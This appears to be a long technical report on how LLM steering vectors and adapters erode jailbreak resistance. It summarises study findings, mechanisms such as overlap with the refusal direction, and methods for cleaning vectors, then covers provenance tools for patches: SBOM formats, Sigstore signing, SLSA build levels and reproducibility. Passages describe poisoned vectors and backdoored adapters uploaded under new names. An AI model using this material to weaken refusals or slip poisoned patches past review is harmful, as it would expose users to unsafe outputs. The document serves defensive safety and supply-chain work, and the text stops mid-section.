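Resistance to jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. Tests with plain harmful requests clearly revealed a problem in only four of them, with drops of 7 to 10 points.

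Goyal and Daumé attribute this to the way a jailbreak disguises a harmful request. When they plotted the activations, harmful requests inside jailbreaks lay much closer to the harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more compliant with harmless-looking requests therefore affects the disguised ones too.

### What the "up to" figures hide

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest audit of this kind. It tested vectors for nine behaviours on six models, using plain harmful requests and two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

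Those are the extremes of several hundred combinations. Averaged over all behaviours and strengths, the change in either direction ranged across models from 1.5 to 4.2 points for plain requests and from 1.4 to 20.6 points with the templates. The larger Qwen models generally changed more than the smallest one, so size offers no obvious protection.

A vector's name is a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made jailbreaks easier, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them harder. One vector, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, reduced the attack success rate but also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

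The measured loss of refusal can depend as much on the judge as on the vector. Xiong and colleagues measured how often Llama-3-8B refused harmful requests from another test set. The unsteered model's refusal rate was 25% according to one automatic judge and 86% according to another. With the compliance vector, the rates fell to 11% and 30%, drops of 14 and 56 percentage points.

Goyal and Daumé report that jailbreak resistance in Llama-3.1-8B fell by 35 to 55%. That drop is relative to a starting rate of 55%, so it equals 19 to 30 percentage points.

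The steering strengths in these papers are not on a common scale:

| Study | Models | Steering strength |
|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and Falcon-H1, 3 to 70 billion parameters | 0.25 to 2 times the average length of the activations; 0.5 or 0.75 in the main tests |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, with a smaller test on GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3 at nine layers for compliance; recalculated at each token for JSON |
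| Goyal and Daumé | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B | Best of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a validation set |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5 at 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion | −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector |

Most of these models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer ones. None of the four studies tested the lowercase vector, and its strength of 2 is outside the range Li and colleagues covered.

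### Overlap with the refusal direction

One proposed mechanism is geometric. Adding a vector v at strength α moves the activations along the refusal direction r by

α × (length of v) × cos(v, r)

If the cosine is negative, the vector pushes the model away from refusing, whatever its maker intended.

*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from the activations of three models raised attack success from 2–8% to 77–100%. It is uncertain how much of an ordinary vector's side effect comes from overlap with this direction.

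Li and colleagues tested this in two ways, first by checking whether a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicts its effect on attack success. In 17 of the 18 cases (six models, each with three kinds of prompt), the cosine explained 61 to 98% of the variation in that effect. It explained 2% for the smallest Qwen model with one of the templates. Each case rests on only nine vectors, but the pattern is consistent.

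They then removed the overlapping part from each vector:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

where r has length one. If overlap were the whole explanation, this would have eliminated the side effect. It reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15 to 25% in five of the models, and by 11% in the smallest. The overlap is therefore a real cause, but the refusal direction as researchers usually estimate it accounts for a minor part of the damage. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may recreate the part they removed.

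Korznikov and colleagues found even less sign of overlap. For the 30 most harmful features in their test, the average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.027. That is close to chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. They think steering interferes with how refusal forms in the early and middle layers, where their random vectors did the most harm.

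These findings can both be right because they concern different kinds of vector. A vector built from texts about sycophancy may well overlap with the refusal direction, while a random vector almost never does and must weaken safeguards some other way. A large negative cosine is therefore a reason for a reviewer to worry, but a cosine near zero, like the lowercase vector's, doesn't prove that a vector is safe.

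### A shift in the first words of the answer

Xiong and colleagues propose a mechanism that concerns the start of the answer. The probability of an answer is a product of two parts:

P(answer | request) = P(first k tokens | request) × P(remaining tokens | request, first k tokens)

Earlier research suggests that safety training mainly affects the first part of an answer. A model that begins with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "Sure" tends to comply. A steering vector for JSON output makes an opening bracket more likely and an apology less likely, which could be enough to prevent the refusal.

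As evidence, the researchers took 125 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and larger the more they differ. On both models they examined, the divergence was highest over the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off.

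This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The divergence measures how much the predictions changed, not whether they went from refusing to complying, although the paper's sample answers do show that shift. A more direct test would restore the unsteered model's first few tokens and check whether the refusals came back.

The two mechanisms are compatible. A push away from refusal inside the model could show up as a different opening word.

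### Removing the harmful part of a vector

In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (ICML 2026), Li and Kasneci, two researchers from the audit team, look for a better direction to remove than the standard refusal direction. They learn one separately for each steering vector. They subtract the vector's component along a trial direction, restore the vector's original length and measure the result. They then adjust the direction to make refusal words more likely at the start of answers to harmful requests, while trying to keep the steering effect close to the original and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests.

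They tested vectors for three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power and confidence in being a capable text model. The table gives the average attack success rate at strength 1, over plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak:

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
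| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The cleaned vectors had 105%, 88% and 113% of the original steering effect on the three models. On harmless requests that sound harmful, the refusal rate rose at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. Three of the six jailbreaks were of types not used in the program's training, and the improvement held for those too.

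The result also supports the idea that an answer's first words matter. The program used only the first four tokens of answers to harmful requests, yet the judge rated the complete answers safer.

Li and Kasneci also cleaned a vector for short answers, their closest example to the lowercase vector. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector raised average attack success by 8 points. The cleaned version lowered it 12.3 points below the unsteered rate and kept the answers just as short.

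Li and Kasneci tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they chose the three main behaviours because they are the easiest to steer. They report that cleaned vectors stay within five points of the unsteered rate, but this is an average over the three behaviours. On Llama-3.1-8B at strength 1.5, the cleaned vector for accepting correction still raised attack success by 12.5 points under one jailbreak and by 7.1 points with no jailbreak. The original vector had raised it by 47.2 and 43.7 points, so cleaning helped a great deal but did not make the vector safe at that strength.

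The method also takes far more work than making a vector. The lowercase vector needs 20 pairs of texts, while the cleaning used 1,844 harmful prompts, 1,000 borderline harmless ones and about 90 minutes on a data-centre graphics card for each vector. Reusing a direction takes less work but is less effective. Removing the average of the three learned directions from a sycophancy vector reduced the increase in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7, while removing a direction learned for that vector brought the attack success rate below the unsteered level.

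As a simpler remedy, Xiong and colleagues included harmful requests paired with refusals in the source texts for their compliance vector. On Llama-3-8B, the only model they tested it on, this cut the success rate for plain harmful requests from 36% to 5%, close to the unsteered model's 4%.

Other kinds of cleaning can make matters worse. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removes a different set of directions to make steering work better. The researchers also applied the cleaned vectors in reverse, which takes only a minus sign in front of the strength. At a reversed strength of 3, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 40% of harmful requests, compared with 33% for the uncleaned vectors. Cleaning a vector therefore produces a new patch, and test results for the old one no longer apply to it.

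## Recording what a patch contains and what it was made from

A test result applies to one patch, on one base model, at particular settings. Anyone relying on it later needs an exact record of all three. Software companies already keep similar records, called software bills of materials (SBOMs), and governments have begun to extend them to AI.

### What a bill of materials is for

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, including the components inside those components. It is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a component that many products share. A company with good SBOMs can search them to find every affected product, instead of having engineers inspect each one.

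The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with 17 partner organisations, sets a demanding standard of completeness. If a component isn't listed, readers should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw in it doesn't affect them.

The same kind of search would help with patches. Suppose someone discovers that an attacker poisoned the 20 text pairs used to make the lowercase vector. To decide what to recall, a company would want to know which of its products load that vector, whether other patches were made from the same texts, and whether anyone has built a new patch from the vector.

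Ordinary SBOM rules may not cover a patch, though. CISA's guidance lets SBOM authors leave out files that contain no code, and it defines a component's digest as the digest of an executable file. The lowercase vector is 4,096 numbers with no code, so the SBOM for a product that includes it could omit it and still follow the guidance.

A patch is harder to identify than a software library. A name, version and digest are usually enough to identify a library, but they leave out a steering vector's base model and settings. Once someone merges an adapter into a model, an investigator could trace the adapter only through a record of what the model was made from.

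### What the existing formats cover

CISA said in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and the data they depend on, as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). CISA's 2026 guidance adds no fields for AI and instead refers readers to a separate list from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026).

That list, published in May, is voluntary and has 50 elements in seven groups. The elements include a model's digest, lineage and known limitations, and each dataset's digest, origin and sensitivity. The list covers fine-tuning, but it has no element for an adapter or a steering vector, and it mentions tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) only as an example. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as AI does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

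Most SBOM authors use one of two file formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project whose version 3 has separate profiles for AI and for datasets. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a trial release that updates both profiles and increases the number of relationship types between components from 59 to 76.

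The table shows where each format has room for the facts that matter about a patch.

| Fact | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the patch | Yes | Yes |
| Base model and parent patches | Ancestors in the `pedigree` section | Relationships to other packages |
| Tokenizer | A component marked as a tokenizer | A separate package or file |
| Source texts or training data | A data component, or a short entry in the model card | A dataset package, or free text |
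| Numerical precision | A named property | A free-form entry |
| Layer, token positions, steering strength | A placeholder for unlisted names | Free-form entries |
| Code that made the patch | The `formulation` section | Relationships to other packages |
| Known limits | `technicalLimitations` | `limitation`, in free text |

Adapters fit these formats better than steering vectors do. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, lists adapters among the derived models whose ancestry an SBOM should record. CycloneDX also has standard keywords for LoRA and two of its variants.

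Someone recording a steering vector has to invent names for the most important settings. One publisher might write `steering_layer` and another `layer_index`, and a search for one name would miss records that use the other. Official names can also be inconsistent. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* defines a property called `tune_method` but uses `tuning_method` in its own example.

CycloneDX also restricts model cards, which hold the fields for training data and limitations, to components of type `machine-learning-model`. A publisher who lists the lowercase vector as plain data loses those fields, so it is better to list it as a model, even though it is only 8 KiB of numbers.

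In SPDX, a steering strength fits most naturally among the hyperparameters, where authors can add any names and values, although SPDX's *hyperparameter* entry defines these as settings fixed before training and users choose a steering strength when they run the model. SPDX's *AI* profile requires a licence for every AI package, but the fields for limitations and training are optional, according to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a third-party summary.

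Software can fill in some of this automatically. In October 2026, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced Pitloom, a tool that builds SPDX records from Python projects and common model formats. A tool like this can read a vector's size from its file, but it can't determine the right layer or strength unless the maker has stored them there.

### A base model named without a version

Many patches identify their base model only by name. On Hugging Face, a name like `meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct` refers to a repository, a folder of files that its owner can change. Each change creates a new commit, a permanent snapshot with its own identifier. Loading a model by name alone normally retrieves the latest snapshot.

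Adapters made with PEFT, Hugging Face's library, come with a configuration file, `adapter_config.json`. Its `base_model_name_or_path` field identifies the base model, but may hold only the path to a folder on the maker's computer, from which others can learn very little. In PEFT releases up to 2025, an optional second field, `revision`, can specify the base model's version. If the maker leaves it empty, PEFT loads whatever is on the repository's main branch at the time of loading.

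The failure happens in four steps:

1. The maker builds a patch on the current snapshot and records only the model's name.
2. The model's publisher changes a file in the repository.
3. A user loads the patch, and the software fetches the new snapshot.
4. Every matrix still has the right shape, so the patch loads without an error.

The publisher may change something other than the weights. A chat model's repository usually includes a chat template, the fixed text that the software wraps around each message. The lowercase vector comes from activations at the last token of each source text, and the template can determine which token that is. If the publisher edits the template, someone who recomputes the vector may get different numbers, and the original vector may work less well. The edit would not change a digest of the weights, so checking the digest would not reveal it.

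Files in a model repository can change at different times. In OWASP CycloneDX's worked example for Qwen-7B, an older Alibaba model, the repository has one commit identifier, the weights have another, the main configuration file and tokenizer share a third, and another configuration file has a fourth.

In that example, the guide gives the full commit identifier for the model and for each file it lists. Its example of a fine-tuned model names Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the ancestor but gives no commit for it. Anyone who copies this second example will produce a valid record that doesn't identify which commit of the ancestor was used.

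Even a commit may not identify the base model, because one snapshot can contain several models. The guide's example repository for Qwen3-8B holds four copies, each quantised to a different precision. A complete reference therefore gives the repository, the commit, the file and the digest. Users can use the commit to find the base model and the digest to check a copy from somewhere else.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the group behind a provenance standard for photos and videos, treats the base model and the fine-tuning data as ingredients of a LoRA adapter. It warns that an adapter works only with the model it came from and isn't practical to reuse on a different architecture. A mismatch is harder to notice when the two models share an architecture, because the adapter loads without an error. Aharon and colleagues found an example of this, a Llama-3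 adapter offered for Llama-3.1.

A vague reference to the base model also makes a recall much larger. If someone finds a problem in one snapshot of a popular model, searching by model name returns the patches for every version, while searching by commit returns only those built on that snapshot.

### A minimum record for a patch

Neither format sets a minimum for patches, and the G7 list doesn't either. The record proposed here has twelve fields, most of which fit into existing CycloneDX or SPDX entries. Under a rule taken from CISA's guidance, if a value is missing, the author must state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. A value marked "unknown" may simply mean that the maker was careless, but if it is marked "withheld", the reader has someone to ask.

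The patch's digest identifies the exact file that the record describes. An adapter also needs a digest for its configuration file, because the scaling factor in that file changes the adapter's effect. Converting a vector to another file format changes its digest even if the numbers stay the same, so the converted file needs its own record that lists the original as its parent.

The base model and the tokenizer have separate fields because either can change without the other. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists tokenizer tampering and malicious adapters among supply-chain risks. Large models usually come in several files (Qwen-7B's weights fill eight), so the record should give a digest for each file.

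Someone with the source texts or training data can rebuild the patch or look for poisoning. A digest of this data is also the only practical way to find other patches made from it, because dataset names are too unreliable. One CycloneDX example lists two datasets under the same name, "UltraFeed-back dataset", although their identifiers point to different collections.

The vector file's digest doesn't cover the layer, token positions, strength or precision, so these go in the same record as the digest, where one signature can later protect everything. The layer entry must state whether numbering starts at 0 or 1, because software differs and "layer 18" could otherwise mean two different layers. The strength entry must state whether the software rescales the vector first.

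The record should give the range of strengths the maker has tested. If it gives only one value, a user can't tell whether a strength of 2.5 is a small adjustment or far outside what was tested. For an adapter, the equivalent entries are its rank, its scaling factor and the matrices it changes.

The code version covers the script that made the patch and the libraries it used. Two people can follow the same description and get different numbers because their software handles templates or rounding differently. The version also matters for security. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) points out that a maker may have trained a model with a vulnerable version of a framework. If so, reviewers can use the recorded version to find the patches to re-examine.

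The parent patches field lists every patch used to make this one, such as the adapters in a merge or the original version of a cleaned vector. This field depends more than any other on the honesty of the person filling it in, because an attacker who adds a backdoor to a public adapter and uploads it under a new name has a strong reason to write "none".

The declared effect should be specific enough for a test to disprove, such as "answers in lowercase on at least 80% of ordinary prompts" rather than "improves style."

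The known limits should include what nobody has tested. Otherwise, if the record doesn't mention jailbreaks, a reader may assume that the maker tested for them and found no problems.

### The record for the lowercase vector

Most of the entries below come from the experiments by Aidakhmetov and colleagues. Digests, commits and software versions depend on the exact files, so for those fields the table shows what the person releasing the vector must enter.

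| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patch | SHA-256 digest of the vector file (4,096 numbers) |
| Base model | `meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct`, with commit, file names and a digest for each weight file |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Digests of the files in the same commit |
| Source texts | 20 pairs of prompts, with and without an instruction to reply in lowercase; digest of the file |
| Layer | 18, with a note on whether counting starts from 0 or 1 |
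| Token positions | The prompt only |
| Strength | 2, with no rescaling of the vector |
| Precision | bfloat16 |
| Code | Commit of the script, with library versions |
| Parent patches | None |
| Declared effect | Answers in lowercase; 83% of answers to 100 harmless prompts passed an automatic check |
| Known limits | Loops if applied to generated tokens at strength 2; about 4% of harmful prompts answered; behaviour on quantised copies and resistance to jailbreaks unknown |

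The strength entry is a single value because the maker has no results for other strengths when the vector is added only to the prompt's tokens. The test at 1.75 added the vector at every token, so it would need its own entry.

An accurate record for the poisoned version of this vector would look almost the same. The digests of the vector and its texts would differ, and the declared effect would be slightly better. Only the stated limits would reveal the poisoning, and only if the maker had tried harmful prompts and reported the result. A record helps people find a patch once they know it is bad, but somebody still has to discover the problem first. Similarly, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says its own list must connect to vulnerability scanners and security advisories to provide real protection.

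A format doesn't ensure that an entry makes sense either. OWASP CycloneDX's guide includes a sample record that lists a model's score as 58.2, with a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72. CISA excludes the accuracy of SBOMs from the scope of its guidance.

### Secret and personal training data

A hospital that wants to share an adapter it trained on patient notes, or a company that regards its training examples as a trade secret, can still complete the record without publishing the data. CycloneDX lets an author mark a dataset as private and link to an access-controlled location, and the G7 list has an element for recording whether a dataset contains personal, medical or copyrighted material.

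The owner can also publish the data's digest without the data. In a later dispute, the owner can show the file to an auditor, who can recompute the digest to check that nobody has substituted a cleaner version. Separate digests for each text would let the auditor check a sample without seeing the rest.

An ordinary digest doesn't hide short or predictable data. Suppose a file contains a standard sentence with one ten-digit phone number in it. Someone who knew the sentence could find the number by computing the digest for each of the ten billion possibilities and looking for a match, which would take a modern graphics card less than a minute. Short source texts for a steering vector have a similar weakness, since a rival who guesses a text exactly can confirm the guess.

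The standard remedy is to add a long random value s, called a salt, before computing the digest:

d = H(s ‖ data)

Here H is the digest function and ‖ means concatenation. The owner publishes d but keeps the salt s secret, and gives both s and the data to the auditor. Without s, nobody else can test a guess about the data against d. But the same texts produce a different d with each new salt, so a public search can no longer find other patches made from them. The owner has to do that search privately.

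A digest of secret data lets the owner prove later which data they used, but users can't check the data for poisoning and have to trust the owner or the auditor. Under CISA's guidance, a recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential information. It seems reasonable to treat the record for a stranger's patch the same way.

A patch can still contain data that was left out of its record. Models can memorise rare passages from their training text, and Natanzi and Tang describe attacks that extract them. The hospital would need to test its adapter for memorised passages before sharing it, however carefully it had protected the notes.

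### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) obliges manufacturers to put an SBOM in the technical documentation of every "product with digital elements", a term that covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under Annex I, the SBOM must use a common machine-readable format and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, but regulators can ask to see it.

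As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 11 December 2027. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents applies earlier, from 11 September 2026.

Germany's cybersecurity agency has written a technical guideline to prepare manufacturers. The guideline is a recommendation, according to a slide presentation (BSI, 2024). The 2025 version accepts CycloneDX 1.6 or later and SPDX 3.0.1 or later, and both formats have fields for AI models (BSI, 2025).

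The Act doesn't clearly cover a patch. It defines software as computer code, so a file that contains only numbers may not count as software or a software component. A manufacturer could perhaps leave the lowercase vector out of its SBOM and still comply. Omitting it would be unwise, because the Act covers the whole product and the manufacturer remains responsible for the product's security, including any weakness the vector introduces.

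The Act also leaves out people who share software outside any commercial activity, as many patch uploaders do. A company that builds one of these patches into a product may therefore need a record from someone with no legal duty to provide it. If the maker won't supply one, the company can compute the digests itself, but it cannot reconstruct the source data or the list of parents.

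## Signing a patch and proving how it was built

Anyone who can replace the lowercase vector on a download page can usually also rewrite the record beside it, including the digests, so that the two still match. A digital signature covering both files lets a user detect the change, provided the user knows who should have signed them.

A signature identifies who signed a file and shows whether the file has changed since, but the signer may still have lied about how they made it. One way to check is build provenance, in which the service that ran the computation signs its own statement of the inputs and outputs. Another is re-derivation, in which an outsider repeats the computation and compares the results.

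### Signing the files

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a signature format for AI models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature covers a whole set of files, such as weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. OMS works with any model format, so makers can use it for patches too.

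The maker of the lowercase vector would put the vector, its record, the 20 text pairs and the script in one folder. The signing tool then does the following:

1. It lists every file in the folder.
2. It computes a digest of each file.
3. It writes the file paths and digests into a list called a manifest.
4. It signs the manifest with a private key.
5. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, leaving the originals unchanged.

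If the maker uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the tool also records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards and stores proof of the entry in the signature file.

To verify the download, a user gives the tool the folder, the signature file and the identity they expect, such as an email address. The tool checks that the signature is valid and belongs to that identity. According to the tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), it also checks the proof of the log entry, then recomputes the digests and compares them with the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM model, where the check succeeds on the original files and fails after someone deletes the configuration file.

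Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat points out, users could then mix signed files that were never meant to work together. An attacker could pair the current lowercase vector with an older record that recommends a different strength, and both signatures would be valid.

Signing only some of the files is risky. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates, which publishers often leave unsigned because they expect to edit them. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack. For an adapter, the bundle must include the configuration file.

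The base model is usually not in the folder. Its digests are in the record, and the maker's signature covers them, but the tool doesn't compare them with the copy on the user's disk, so the user has to do that separately.

### Sigstore accounts, certificates and plain keys

OMS lets the maker choose how to prove their identity. With a plain key, the maker generates a private key and publishes the matching public key. With a certificate, an issuer vouches that a public key belongs to a named person or organisation.

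With Sigstore, the maker doesn't have to keep a signing key. The maker logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify the model after the certificate expires, because the maker publishes the certificate and the proof of the log entry with the model. Automated systems such as GitHub Actions can also sign, under an identity that names the workflow.

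These methods fail differently:

| Method | If someone steals it | If the maker loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key | The thief can sign as the maker until every user stops trusting the key, and no public list shows what they signed | Old signatures still work, but the maker must get a new public key to every user |
| Certificate from an issuer | The thief can sign until the certificate expires or the issuer revokes it, if users' software checks for revocation | The issuer can certify a new key under the same name |
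| Sigstore account | The thief can sign until the maker recovers the account, but every signature appears in the public log | The maker can't sign under that identity, and users must learn a new one |

A self-signed certificate has no outside issuer, so it offers little more than a plain key.

The theft of a plain key also casts doubt on the maker's earlier signatures, since nobody can prove which ones came before the theft. Sigstore's log entries have timestamps, so users can keep trusting signatures made before the theft. The log can also expose an employee who signs a model in the company's name without permission, but only if somebody watches it. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity, but a hobbyist who has signed one vector probably won't.

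With any of these methods, the user still has to know whose signature to expect. If they copy the expected identity from the download page, an attacker who controls the page can put their own identity there. In *Re: Best practices for signature verification*, a message to a security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) argues that newer signing tools are worse than the much older PGP at distributing public keys. He says PGP's developers at least try to solve the problem, while the developers of the other tools have given up. Sigstore makes checking the signer somewhat easier, because an email address is easier to recognise than a key, but the user still has to find out the right address.

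Someone who needs only one version of a patch can avoid the question by recording its digest after reviewing it and rejecting any file that doesn't match. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, calls this digest pinning. It protects against altered or swapped files, but each new version needs a new digest. A signature lets the user recognise later versions from the same maker.

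### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and marks them with a "Signed" badge, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate they need to check signatures from NGC too, so someone who took over NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Only users with an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

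IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and tells users which IBM address to expect, but it calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that automatically signs each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity. This takes no effort from the maker, but anyone who stole the account could get a valid signature for a file just by uploading it.

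A signature made at upload also doesn't show what happened to the file beforehand. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it before publication, and suggests signing it again at publication.

Kliukovkin reports that producers have begun to sign, but that checking signatures when a model is served is still manual. None of the eight steering tools that Yan and colleagues audited checks signatures, so a user would have to verify a signed lowercase vector by hand before loading it. Ordinary software is further ahead. Sigstore lists Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, which distribute software packages, among the services that adopted its signed attestations between May 2024 and January 2025.

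### Build levels and source levels

A valid signature on the lowercase vector doesn't show that the maker computed it from the 20 text pairs. To show how they built a file, software developers use SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for recording the build and protecting it. In a 2023 post on its security blog, Google argued that SLSA needs no special extension for AI, because training, like a software build, turns inputs into an output file, and the training data is one of its dependencies. Google accepted that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models.

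SLSA version 1.2 defines three build levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | What it adds for the lowercase vector |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A provenance statement exists | It catches honest mistakes, such as using the wrong version of the texts, but anyone can forge it |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the statement | Nobody can alter the vector or the statement afterwards without detection, and forging the statement takes a deliberate attack |
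| L3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from them | The maker's script, or another customer's build, can't forge the statement without exploiting a flaw that most attackers couldn't |

Even L3 depends on the honesty of the people who run the build service. It also covers only a single build, so an L3 vector can come from a base model with no provenance. A working draft of SLSA has further tracks for dependencies and build environments.

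For jobs that don't need a graphics card, Google suggests using existing build services such as GitHub Actions. The lowercase vector could plausibly be built this way, because making it means running 40 short texts through a little over half of the model's layers, which an ordinary processor can do if the machine has enough memory. Adapter training is harder to move to such a service because it usually needs a graphics card.

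SLSA's source track has four levels and covers how people change the build's inputs. For a steering vector, those inputs include the script and the text pairs.

- **L1:** The maker keeps the files in a version control system.
- **L2:** The system preserves the full history and issues signed evidence of who changed what, and when.
- **L3:** The system enforces the organisation's own rules, such as required tests.
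- **L4:** Two trusted people review every change.

This would help if someone poisoned a clean set of pairs already in the repository. The history would show the altered words and the account that changed them, and a reviewer might ask why anyone had replaced "refrigerator" with "bartender". It would help much less if the texts were poisoned from the start. SLSA lists harmful changes that look harmless to reviewers, and reviewers who approve changes without reading them, as threats it doesn't address.

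### A provenance statement for the lowercase vector

The table shows how the vector's details fit into SLSA's format.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| `subject` | Name and SHA-256 digest of the vector file |
| `buildType` | Identifier of the recipe: run both sets of texts, average the last-token activations in each, and subtract |
| `externalParameters` | Script repository, text-pair file, base model, layer 18, bfloat16 |
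| `internalParameters` | Type of processor or graphics card, and driver version |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Commit of the script; SHA-256 digests of the text-pair file, each base-model weight file, the tokenizer, the chat template and the libraries |
| `builder.id` | Identifier of the build service |
| `metadata` | Run number, start time and finish time |

Whoever requests the build sets the external parameters, so a verifier must check them. The build service sets the internal parameters, which are mainly useful for repeating the computation or investigating a problem.

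SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, even at L3, so a statement could meet L3 without a digest for the text pairs. Under the stricter rule proposed here, a reviewer should reject provenance unless it includes digests for the patch, its source texts or training data, the base model and the code.

The steering strength and token positions are missing from the table because they don't affect how the maker computes the vector. Only the maker's signature on the record protects them.

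### How a verifier checks the statement

A verifier first decides which build services to trust, and records each one's public key and the highest SLSA level they will accept from it. For each patch, they then take these steps:

1. Check the signature on the statement against the trusted keys.
2. Check that the digest in `subject` matches the downloaded file.
3. Look up the build service's level.
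4. Compare the source repository, recipe and external parameters with the expected values, and reject any parameter they don't recognise.
5. If they wish, check the provenance of the dependencies in the same way.

Without the comparison in step 4, an attacker could copy the repository, change the texts and run the build on a trusted service. The statement would be genuine, and only the unexpected repository name would reveal the attack.

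SLSA suggests that users take the expected values from the producer, the source repository, or the first version they accept. All of these protect against an outsider who tampers with an honest maker's patch, but not against a dishonest maker, who controls the repository and supplies the values. SLSA lists organisations that deliberately produce malicious software among its exclusions.

### Recomputing the vector

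A third party who has the text pairs, base model and script can recompute the vector without trusting the build service. If the new file has the same digest as the published one, those inputs produce that vector. Repeating the build on independent services is one way to meet SLSA's requirements, but it isn't mandatory.

Debian, a version of Linux, got more than 96% of its packages to come out identical in repeated test builds, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026). Publishers of AI models are far from matching this. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face, and none recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to make the files.

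The researchers then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each part, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

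This affects steering vectors because many people apply them to quantised base models. A 4-bit copy has a different digest from the base model in the vector's record, and users usually have no easy way to prove that the copy came from that model.

Mismatches can arise even when everyone is honest, because computers round numbers as they calculate. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers just above 256 are two apart, so adding 1 to 256 and then adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Graphics cards usually keep running totals at higher precision, which reduces the effect, but different cards and libraries still add numbers in different orders. Liu and Tsai's mismatch came from a compiler setting that combines a multiplication and an addition into one step, so the processor rounds once instead of twice.

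Subtracting two averages makes these errors larger relative to the result. Suppose one of the 4,096 numbers averages 1.00 for the texts with the lowercase instruction and 0.98 for those without it. An error of 0.002 in one average is about 0.2% of that average but 10% of the 0.02 difference that goes into the vector.

### How much difference to allow

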